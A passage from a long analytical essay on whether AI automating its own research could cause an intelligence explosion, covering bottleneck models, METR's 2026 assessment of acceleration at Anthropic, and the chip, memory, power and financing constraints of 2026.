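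Thorstad also cited chess, where exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026), the philosopher who co-founded Giving What We Can, points out that this depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in rating but exponentially in odds. Ord doesn't claim that odds are the right scale. His point weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it applies equally to forecasters who describe progress in intelligence as exponential.

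### The slowest step

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, puts Thorstad's point about bottlenecks into a formula. It gives the overall gain when a share p of the work becomes s times faster:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ s)

Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that a superhuman coder would make coding about 100 times faster but research only about five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. By Amdahl's law, a fivefold gain requires coding to take up about 81% of the work. If it took up half, research would not quite double in speed. Their estimate doesn't rely on this simple calculation, because they expect a company with almost unlimited programming labour to reorganize its projects to use more of it, which would raise coding's effective share of the work. That is reasonable, but it makes the fivefold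 estimate depend on a guess about how flexible research is.

The best reply to the objection is that AI would also take over the remaining tasks. If 90% of the work runs 100 times faster, the overall gain is about ninefold, and it rises to about 50-fold if 99% does. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which automation can cause an explosion despite bottlenecks if it spreads fast enough through both software and hardware research. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks will slow research.

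### Experiments need compute

A shortage of compute is a more stubborn bottleneck, because a better AI can learn to plan research but can't make a fixed number of chips perform more operations than they are built for. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far labour can stand in for it. They combine research compute, K, and labour, L, into a single quantity of research effort, F:

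F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here γ is the weight of compute, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily one input replaces the other. Suppose both have equal weight, compute stays fixed and labour grows a thousandfold. The result depends almost entirely on σ:

- If σ is 2, research effort grows 266-fold.
- If σ is 1, where the formula reduces to a simple product of powers, it grows about 32-fold.
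- If σ is 0.5, it doesn't quite double, however much more labour arrives.

When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and the condition for an explosion is still that r exceeds 1. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a human team of constant size could then set off an explosion without AI. When σ is exactly 1, labour counts only in proportion to its weight. With Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01, progress would accelerate only if compute's weight were below about 28%.

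To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. Their first version of the model gave a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. At that value, a tenfold fall in the relative price of compute would raise the ratio about 380-fold, compared with about threefold if σ were 0.5.

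Their second version gave −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. The two versions disagree because they count different things. The first counts FLOP. The second counts experiments close to the size of the largest models:

number of near-frontier experiments = x × research compute ÷ training compute of a frontier model

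The factor x allows for smaller trials. If a trial a thousandth of full size is informative enough, x is 1,000.

As FLOP became much cheaper, companies spent a growing share of their money on them, as buyers do when a cheaper input can replace a more expensive one. But frontier models grew faster than FLOP became cheaper, so the cost of a full-size trial rose. If the price of a FLOP falls tenfold while the largest model takes a thousand times as many, for example, a full-size trial costs a hundred times more. In the version that measures the price of compute by the cost of these trials, the same spending suggests that companies can't manage without compute, because they spent a growing share on it even as its price rose.

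The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for the ratio of research to training compute only for OpenAI in 2024, and they applied that ratio, one to three, to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, so that regression's very close fit is no reason to prefer it.

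More efficient algorithms don't directly increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because they reduce the compute needed for the trials and the frontier model in the same proportion, but better judgement might. If AI researchers could learn as much from a trial a ten-thousandth of full size as people learn from one a thousandth of full size, x would rise tenfold without any new chips. The AI Futures Project calls this kind of skill research taste and makes it central to its newer model. In that model, an explosion depends on whether taste improves faster than good experiments become harder to find. The project's simulations range from superintelligence within months to a loop that stalls until the lab gets more compute.

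I find no decisive answer in this evidence.

 The transformer is a warning against relying too much on small trials, which would have understated its value.

### The time between rounds

In the equation behind the 17-month example, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into about 19 months, and software becomes infinitely good less than two months after reaching the tenfold pace. Ord traces this result to the assumption that improvement feeds back continuously. In reality, an AI system has to design a successor, which someone has to train and deploy before it can contribute. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time.

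He proves that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if two conditions hold. The generation times must shrink fast enough for infinitely many rounds of improvement to fit into a finite period, and the improvements must add up without limit. If there is a minimum generation time, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity at a finite date, however much each round adds.

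Ord illustrates this with a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then work twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. The total time approaches four years. If no round can take less than three months, the first four doublings still take 45 months, but after that computers become 16 times faster each year and the pace stops rising. Progress would still be extraordinarily fast, but computer speed would no longer become infinite within four years.

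Frontier training runs can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' example, the third doubling takes less time than that, and the ninth takes about 16 days. One run could deliver several doublings, so the example isn't impossible, but by the ninth doubling a lab with three-month runs would need nearly six doublings from a single run. The lab could also improve an existing model repeatedly through post-training, or shorten training with more efficient methods. Nobody knows how far either approach can go. When the AI Futures Project added training time to its model in August 2026, very fast takeoffs became less likely.

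Ord expects growth in an explosion to accelerate while automation shortens each round of improvement, settle into a fast exponential once the rounds can get no shorter, and level off as AI approaches some limit. He warns that this doesn't make the process safe, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year. He also shows that measurements over a limited period can't confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about what happens later, which is a problem for every estimate of r.

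Philip Trammell's *The bounded parallelizability of R&D* (2026) concerns a related limit, which is that some problems have to be solved in order. If a project needs ten week-long experiments, each depending on the result of the last, it takes ten weeks with five researchers or with five million. Faster thinking shortens the pauses between experiments, but extra copies of the same researcher don't help. Chan and colleagues cite the paper when they warn that the usual equations may fail for extremely large amounts of research labour, since economists have checked them only against growth of a few percent a year.

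In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), Tom Cunningham and colleagues define a threshold to look for, self-sustaining acceleration, at which AI can keep accelerating its own progress without any growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. Drawing on that work, Chan and colleagues conclude that AI hasn't crossed the threshold but that newer systems are probably getting close. A better estimate of r would require companies to disclose how much of their research spending goes to people, to experiments and to running AI researchers.

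### Automated researchers use chips too

Human researchers think without using a lab's chips, but automated ones don't, so every idea they have costs compute. Chan and colleagues estimate how many of them a single company could run. OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10¹³ tokens a day. In a test of AI research tasks, models produced about 5 × 10⁵ tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as a researcher's working day:

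10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

That is 20 million researchers. The estimated range is 2 million to 200 million, which allows for a tenfold error in either direction in the number of tokens. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to run than today's models, and that OpenAI will use all of this capacity for research and none for customers.

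Automated researchers need far less compute to think than to run experiments. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, at two FLOP per parameter, a day of one researcher's thinking takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Barnett estimates that developing FlashAttention took 6.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, enough for 6,200 such days. One of DeepSeek's smaller trial runs for V3 used enough compute for about 190,000 days.

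The 20 million researchers would use 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day. If the company had an equal amount of compute for experiments, each researcher would get 10¹⁷ FLOP a day and would need 17 years to accumulate enough for one project the size of FlashAttention. If 2,000 human researchers had the same compute for experiments, each could run more than one such project a day. Most of the automated researchers would have to spend their time on theory, on very small trials or on choosing experiments for others to run.

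A lab in this position would do better to run fewer AI researchers and give them more compute for experiments. OpenBrain does this in *AI 2027*. In June 2027 it uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 copies of its best model and 25% to run experiments.

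## METR's 2026 study of progress inside Anthropic

Anthropic already has a small version of OpenBrain's workforce. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The evaluation group METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to find out whether such help speeds up progress. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause.

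### METR's access

METR asked whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster and how much of any change came from AI. Between 12 August and 29 October, it held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

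Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR also never asked to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR could compare Anthropic's figures with one another, but it didn't rerun the tests on those models.

METR had not expected a large effect. If ideas get harder to find and training compute grows no faster than before, a clear acceleration in progress requires some other input to grow very fast. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

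### Measuring the pace

METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index. It compared how fast the scores rose in two periods:

acceleration = yearly rise in AECI since October 2025 ÷ yearly rise before October 2025

The estimated speedup was 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic made roughly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. If AECI rises with the logarithm of effective compute, as in Ho and colleagues' formula, doubling its yearly rise squares the yearly growth factor of effective compute, so tenfold growth would become 100-fold.

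Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 when it released its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that the public hasn't seen, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, whose training ended between July and October. These newer models make a lasting change in pace more plausible, because the released models alone could show just one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace.

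The confidence interval understates the real uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of which models to include. When METR tried different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said that gap might exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

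METR's overall conclusion is a judgment based partly on evidence it couldn't publish. Most of the team settled on about twice the earlier rate, and METR wrote that it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times that rate. Unlike the confidence interval, this range has no stated probability.

The comparison also depends on the earlier period, from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow for Anthropic. If Anthropic's normal pace was 25% faster than the scores from those months suggest, the acceleration falls from a factor of 1.9 to about 1.5. Reasoning models also arrived during that period. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and linked it to reasoning models. That change of method doesn't require AI to do research.

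AECI covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic's models may be improving more slowly at messier work, such as deciding which experiment to run next, and that work matters a great deal for automating research. METR also said its estimate might be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

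### Why METR credits AI

METR was most confident in its conclusion that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, because it had Anthropic's figures and could check the growth rate directly. Training compute may still have kept growing at its old rate.

AI's role in the acceleration is much harder to establish. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so readers can't check the 80% figure.

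In the published interviews, Anthropic's staff gave different explanations for the speed-up. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. The staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. They had reported about half that a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and individual productivity isn't the same as the company's productivity. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already recommended that such surveys use a larger sample and more precise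 answer options, and pointed out that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

The amount of code merged is a more objective measure, though it still needs interpretation. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), giving a personal view that others at METR dispute, estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is as useful and as concise as it was before 2025. If agents write twice as many lines to do the same job, the eightfold rise in code reflects only a fourfold rise in work done.

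Anthropic also tried to measure how much of its research AI does, using a scale on which AI can assist, collaborate, lead while a person supervises, or work with no human involvement. By August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, and it collaborated or led in more than 90%. It did none of the measured work without human involvement. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people.

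IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. Because the rater comes from the same model family, it might misjudge Claude's contribution. The share of tasks Claude leads also doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done, since leading a quarter of the work may save little time if the remaining tasks are the slow ones.

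### From faster progress to faster researchers

Doubling the pace of progress through AI help would require researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra, who had no part in her METR colleagues' study, sets out the reasoning in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Training compute supplies part of the growth in effective compute. If that part doesn't accelerate, algorithms have to make up the difference:

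required speed-up in algorithmic progress = (1 + s) ÷ s

Here s is the share of the earlier growth, measured in orders of magnitude, that came from algorithms. Algorithms now have to improve three times as fast if they supplied half of that growth, or 2.5 times as fast if they supplied two-thirds. Cotra estimates a factor of about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to between 2 and 3 because AI may not have caused all of the acceleration.

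Researchers also need compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that it matters as much as labour, so that the pace of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of each. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much effective labour. She raises this to about ten times, because faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, and notes that the result is close to the 12-fold gain in the staff polls.

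The agreement is interesting but doesn't confirm much. METR gives the polls little weight, and Cotra calls her figure very uncertain. Her estimate would change considerably if labour and experiments weren't equally important, and Whitfill and Wu couldn't determine from their data whether they are.

### What Anthropic kept back

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public therefore has to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Even the full evidence might not settle the matter, since researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret much of it.

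Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, replied the same day and agreed with much of what METR had found. In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that the size of the effect was hard to quantify. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to go faster, which would increase the risks. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

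His second reason has some merit, because a list of what works would help competitors. But the redactions also cover the evidence for AI's share of the speed-up, and Anthropic's earlier public account had been more reassuring than its private one. In August the company said publicly that AI made its research much faster, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97. METR judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

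The difference between "nearly two" and "two" matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at two. The company reaches it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI research automation is a plausible cause. In a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it might reach the threshold imminently. Cotra thinks it already has. In a companion review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

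### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind described its own progress very differently in October 2026. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the lab saw no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and investment in its organization.

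Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief, instead emphasised recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors. In an interview published on 29 November, he called it a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both accounts could be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, AI may be doing much of the work needed to keep progress steady, which would make it a major factor in the gains even though the rate hadn't changed. Kavukcuoglu spoke at least four weeks after the October report and may have had newer models in mind. Or he may have used the term loosely, since AI that writes code under close supervision does in some sense help to build its successor.

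The difference between Google DeepMind and Anthropic could also be real. Anthropic may get more out of AI help, or part of its acceleration may be a recovery from a slow period that Google DeepMind didn't have. The two companies' indexes may also contain different tests, so the difference in their slopes doesn't show how far apart the labs are.

### Compute outside the training run

Anthropic's progress can evidently speed up without faster growth in training compute. That is good evidence against forecasts based only on the size of training runs, and it fits Kaplan's later statement that recent gains have come mostly from algorithms. But Anthropic's stock of hardware wasn't fixed. METR ruled out only an acceleration in training compute, and the company may also have been adding compute for experiments and for running its AI agents.

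AI help can itself increase the need for compute, both to run experiments and to run the AI agents. The researcher who now tries far more ideas needs more compute to test them, unless each trial gets smaller, and 30,000 agents use chips all day. Anthropic has disclosed how it divides some of its compute. In one week of July, 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development went to safety work. Such shares don't show how fast its total compute is growing.

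If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes 6.25 times as much effective labour when compute for experiments stays on its old trend. If that compute has risen to twice its old trend, about 3.1 times as much labour is enough. An outsider who sees only the faster progress can't tell which case applies, and in the second case might credit AI researchers with some of the progress that came from new chips.

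The ambiguity is greater if labour and experiments are poor substitutes, as they are in Whitfill and Wu's formula when σ is 0.5. An acceleration as large as METR's central estimate would then probably have needed more experiments as well. For the same reason, METR's result can't show whether r would be above 1 if the stock of chips were fixed.

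## Chips, power and money in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic's models improved faster while the AI industry bought enormous amounts of hardware. The year is therefore a good test of the claim that physical and economic limits were about to stop progress. Dettmers made that claim on 10 December 2025 and gave scaling one more year, or perhaps two. The first is nearly over. His view of memory has held up well, but his claim about the price of calculation was already wrong when he made it. Other predictions can't be judged before the end of 2027.

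### Calculations per dollar

Dettmers wrote that GPUs reached their best performance per unit of cost around 2018, and he attributed later gains to one-off features such as arithmetic with fewer bits. Using fewer bits can make progress look faster than it is. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a 1,000-fold gain in AI computing over eight years. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, point out that Huang compared 16-bit arithmetic on the P100 chip of 2016 with 4-bit arithmetic on the B200 of 2024. The B200 figure also relied on sparsity, a shortcut that doubles a chip's speed when half the numbers in a calculation are zero. Fewer bits account for a factor of about four and sparsity for a factor of two, leaving a gain of about 130-fold.

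Their own study covers 102 Nvidia data-center GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and compares 16-bit speeds without sparsity:

| Measure | Growth per year | Growth per year for each dollar of price |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit calculations per second | 62% | 41% |
| Memory size | 23% | 9% |
| Memory bandwidth (data moved per second) | 23% | 8% |
| Release price | 15% | – |

However, much of the growth over those 18 years came from 16-bit circuits and Tensor Cores, which Nvidia introduced in 2016 and 2017, so the average doesn't show growth after 2018.

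Data from Epoch AI allow a rough estimate for the later years. Epoch's measure multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. By this measure, Nvidia's GB300, a 2025 chip, has about 200 times the performance of the P100 at 5.5 times the inflation-adjusted price, which makes it about 37 times more cost-effective. The GB300's lower precision still makes the gain look slightly larger than it is. Halving the bits normally doubles a chip's speed, but Del Sozzo and colleagues note that the closely related B300 runs 3.1 times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit. If the speed only doubled, the GB300's gain would be about 24-fold.

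The leading chip of 2018, Nvidia's V100, was about 6.6 times as fast as the P100 in 16-bit arithmetic. If the V100 cost one to two times as much as the P100, calculations per dollar rose about four- to sevenfold between 2018 and 2025, or 20 to 33% a year. So performance per dollar has kept rising since 2018, though more slowly than the usual headline figure suggests.

That figure is the 49% a year mentioned earlier, which Epoch AI measured on chips sold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and GB300. Prices also depend on the buyer. Google's TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as the GB300, partly because Google designs the chip itself and doesn't pay Nvidia's profit margin.

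Dettmers also predicted that GPUs would never again improve meaningfully, apart from their memory and packaging. The sales data end three weeks after his essay, which is too early to test this. Nvidia has only recently begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, and Epoch AI notes that the company had booked no Rubin sales by July. Lockwood (2026) suggests in *GTC 2026 recap* that Rubin chips might cost nearly five times as much per watt as Blackwell chips, because Nvidia tends to price chips by their value to the customer. Rubin could then do far more work per watt but hardly any more per dollar. Testing the prediction will require results from real workloads at known prices, probably in 2027.

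Computing can become more expensive even as chips improve. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the effective-altruist careers organisation 80,000 Hours, writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the price of compute has historically fallen about 30% a year but rose 30% in four months in early 2026. He suspects that demand for coding agents may have caused the rise.

### Memory and whole racks

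Dettmers was right that moving data limits chips more than arithmetic does. At the rates in the table, arithmetic per dollar doubles every two years, while memory bandwidth per dollar takes about nine years to double. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the ratio of 16-bit arithmetic speed to memory bandwidth has risen by about a third each year. Programs that have to wait for data therefore leave a larger share of each new generation's arithmetic capacity idle.

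Dettmers expected improvements to whole racks and data centers to run out in 2026 or 2027, but so far they haven't. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first figure covers memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic, so improvements in memory and links appear to have added a further factor of about 1.8. Some of that is faster memory, which Dettmers had allowed for, and the published summary doesn't separate it from better racks.

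Nvidia's coming Kyber rack will need 600 kilowatts, compared with about 120 for a Blackwell rack and about 40 for a rack of Hopper chips (the generation of the H100), according to Centrum.cz's *Nvidia Kyber navýší spotřebu racku na 75násobek aktuálního průměru*. The average rack in existing data centers draws about 8 kilowatts, and hardly any of those buildings have the wiring or cooling for Kyber. Kyber may bring a large gain or confirm that gains are shrinking, but the result will come too late to judge the prediction before the end of 2027.

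The one-year version of the prediction about scaling looks wrong. Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model partly to extra compute, so adding compute still helped in 2026. The two-year version runs until December 2027.

### New capacity and new sites

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. That is well below the roughly sixfold growth of 2023, but it is hardly a halt. If performance per dollar grows 49% a year, spending has to grow about 1.7-fold a year to make up the rest:

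1.49 × 1.68 ≈ 2.5

More than half of the growth, measured in orders of magnitude, therefore comes from spending more money. Epoch AI puts AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year already. If it grew 1.7-fold a year for two more years, it would reach about $2.8 trillion, close to a tenth of US GDP. The amount of money needed is a stronger reason to expect a slowdown than any physical limit, and it would apply even if chips kept improving at their present rate.

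Training runs face a similar constraint. Compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, twice as fast as sales of new computing power are growing now. If both rates continued, the largest runs' share of the industry's new chips would double every year. One run still takes a small share, so this can continue for a while, but not indefinitely.

The largest known data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Its predecessor, Colossus 1, held the record in September 2024 with 100,000, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing power every seven. Computing power has grown faster because newer chips do more computation per watt, an improvement of about 40% a year on these figures.

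The biggest sites now approach a gigawatt, roughly what a million American homes use, and take about two years to build. Land is easier to secure than the other things a site needs. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) lists these as a large power connection, finished work on the link to the grid, permits, equipment and builders. Anthropic and its partner Fluidstack secured 1.43 gigawatts by leasing five sites of 168 to 430 megawatts from several developers, which lets permitting and construction proceed at the sites in parallel.

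Announced plans are much larger. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations*, Huang said in August that OpenAI had committed to 12 gigawatts by 2030. Forss (2026) reports in *The AI infrastructure paradox* that applications to connect to the grid in Britain rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts, but warns that announced demand is a poor guide to lasting investment. A developer can apply for a connection long before it has a customer or a loan, so these figures are weak evidence of how many data centers developers will build.

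### The scarcest input

In late 2026 the scarcest input was probably high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI chip's arithmetic circuits. The earlier bottleneck was packaging, the step that joins memory and arithmetic circuits on one base. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) dates the packaging shortage to late 2024 and early 2025. It eased as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC added capacity, and then memory ran short. By the end of 2025 memory made up about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from half at the start of 2024.

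AI companies can't easily end this shortage by paying more. Four chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, but only about 12% of its most advanced arithmetic circuits. They can get more of those circuits by outbidding phone makers, but they already buy nearly all the memory, so its supply grows only as fast as three manufacturers can expand. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines.

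Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites a JP Morgan forecast that ordinary memory will cost five times as much at the end of 2026 as in 2024, because factories have switched to the kind AI needs. Sanjay Mehrotra, who runs the memory maker Micron, expects supply to be much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026. Each AI chip is also using more memory, and SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia's Rubin Ultra to carry a terabyte.

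People in the industry disagree about the main bottleneck. The Czech article on Kyber suggests that electricity may be a tighter limit than memory, while The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck, citing Huang's estimate that a gigawatt of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. OpenAI's Sam Altman warned that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders from a few labs, which can only open data centers so fast. If he is right, the memory shortage could become a glut once enough new factories open.

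The memory shortage fits Dettmers's view that clever ideas can't speed up a physical industry. The shortage also makes ideas that save memory, such as DeepSeek's compressed cache, more valuable.

### Who pays for it

For years the largest technology companies could pay for data centers out of their own earnings, but that is ending. In June Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that they would have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or spend their savings.

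AI companies' revenue has grown faster than their spending plans. Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. OpenAI's had passed $25 billion by February. That growth helped Anthropic borrow money for hardware it could not have bought with its own cash, through companies set up for the purpose. Epoch AI traces nearly $50 billion of debt to Anthropic's build-out, about $15 billion for the five sites and $34.5 billion for Google's TPU chips.

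Broadcom, which sells the TPU systems, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip loans if Anthropic stopped paying. Of that sum, $24 billion pays 5.75% interest. Another $4.5 billion has no such promise, is repaid only after the rest, and pays 8.5%. Lenders were therefore willing to rely on Anthropic alone to repay them, but only for a small part of the money and at a higher rate. In August Epoch AI concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth in compute.

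Investors became much more nervous in the autumn. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). An index of chipmakers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), listed worries about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction.

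Companies that borrow money to rent out AI chips were among the most exposed. CoreWeave, for example, planned to spend $37 to $39 billion in 2026 and paid $846 million in interest in the third quarter. Its shares have fallen by a third this year, and Fakti.bg reports that shares of its competitor IREN fell 42% in a month. The same article cites estimates that about a quarter of Nvidia's revenue next year could come from companies it has invested in. Financial trouble at those companies would therefore hurt Nvidia too.

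The wider economy depends less on the build-out than one might expect from the amount invested. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. But in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the money is spent on imports. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings his estimate to about 0.6%. About half of the gain therefore depends on share prices, and a long slump in the market could undo that half even if data-center construction continued.

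### How dearer finance would reach research

Higher interest rates alone would do limited damage. If a lab repays a loan for chips in five equal yearly payments, each payment is:

yearly payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻⁵)

Here r is the interest rate. On $24 billion, the payment is about $5.7 billion at 5.75% and $6.1 billion at 8.5%, so the same hardware would cost about 8% more at the higher rate. Losing Broadcom's promise alone would probably add less than that, because the lenders who get 8.5% are also charging for being repaid last. Interest matters so little because AI chips lose their value quickly, so most of each payment repays the loan itself.

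A refusal to lend would hurt much more, and research could suffer more than deployment. Suppose a lab plans to split its expected chips evenly between customers and research, but lenders pull back and it gets only 80% of them. If it keeps serving every customer, because their payments cover its debts, research gets 30% of the expected total instead of 50%, a cut of two-fifths. That would leave fewer chips for both its experiments and its automated researchers.

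A lab could protect its research by letting customers wait. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers faced usage limits and outages because the company was short of servers. But if customers leave, the lab loses revenue and will find it harder to get its next loan.

The autumn's losses may not affect the labs for a while. Anthropic's chip lenders have already committed the money and are releasing it in about 16 stages, with around $24 billion due by summer 2027. A slump could even help a lab with strong revenue if weaker buyers cancelled their orders and memory became cheaper. The labs most at risk are those that need new loans in 2027, before their revenue can cover the hardware they have promised to buy.

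### Capability and use

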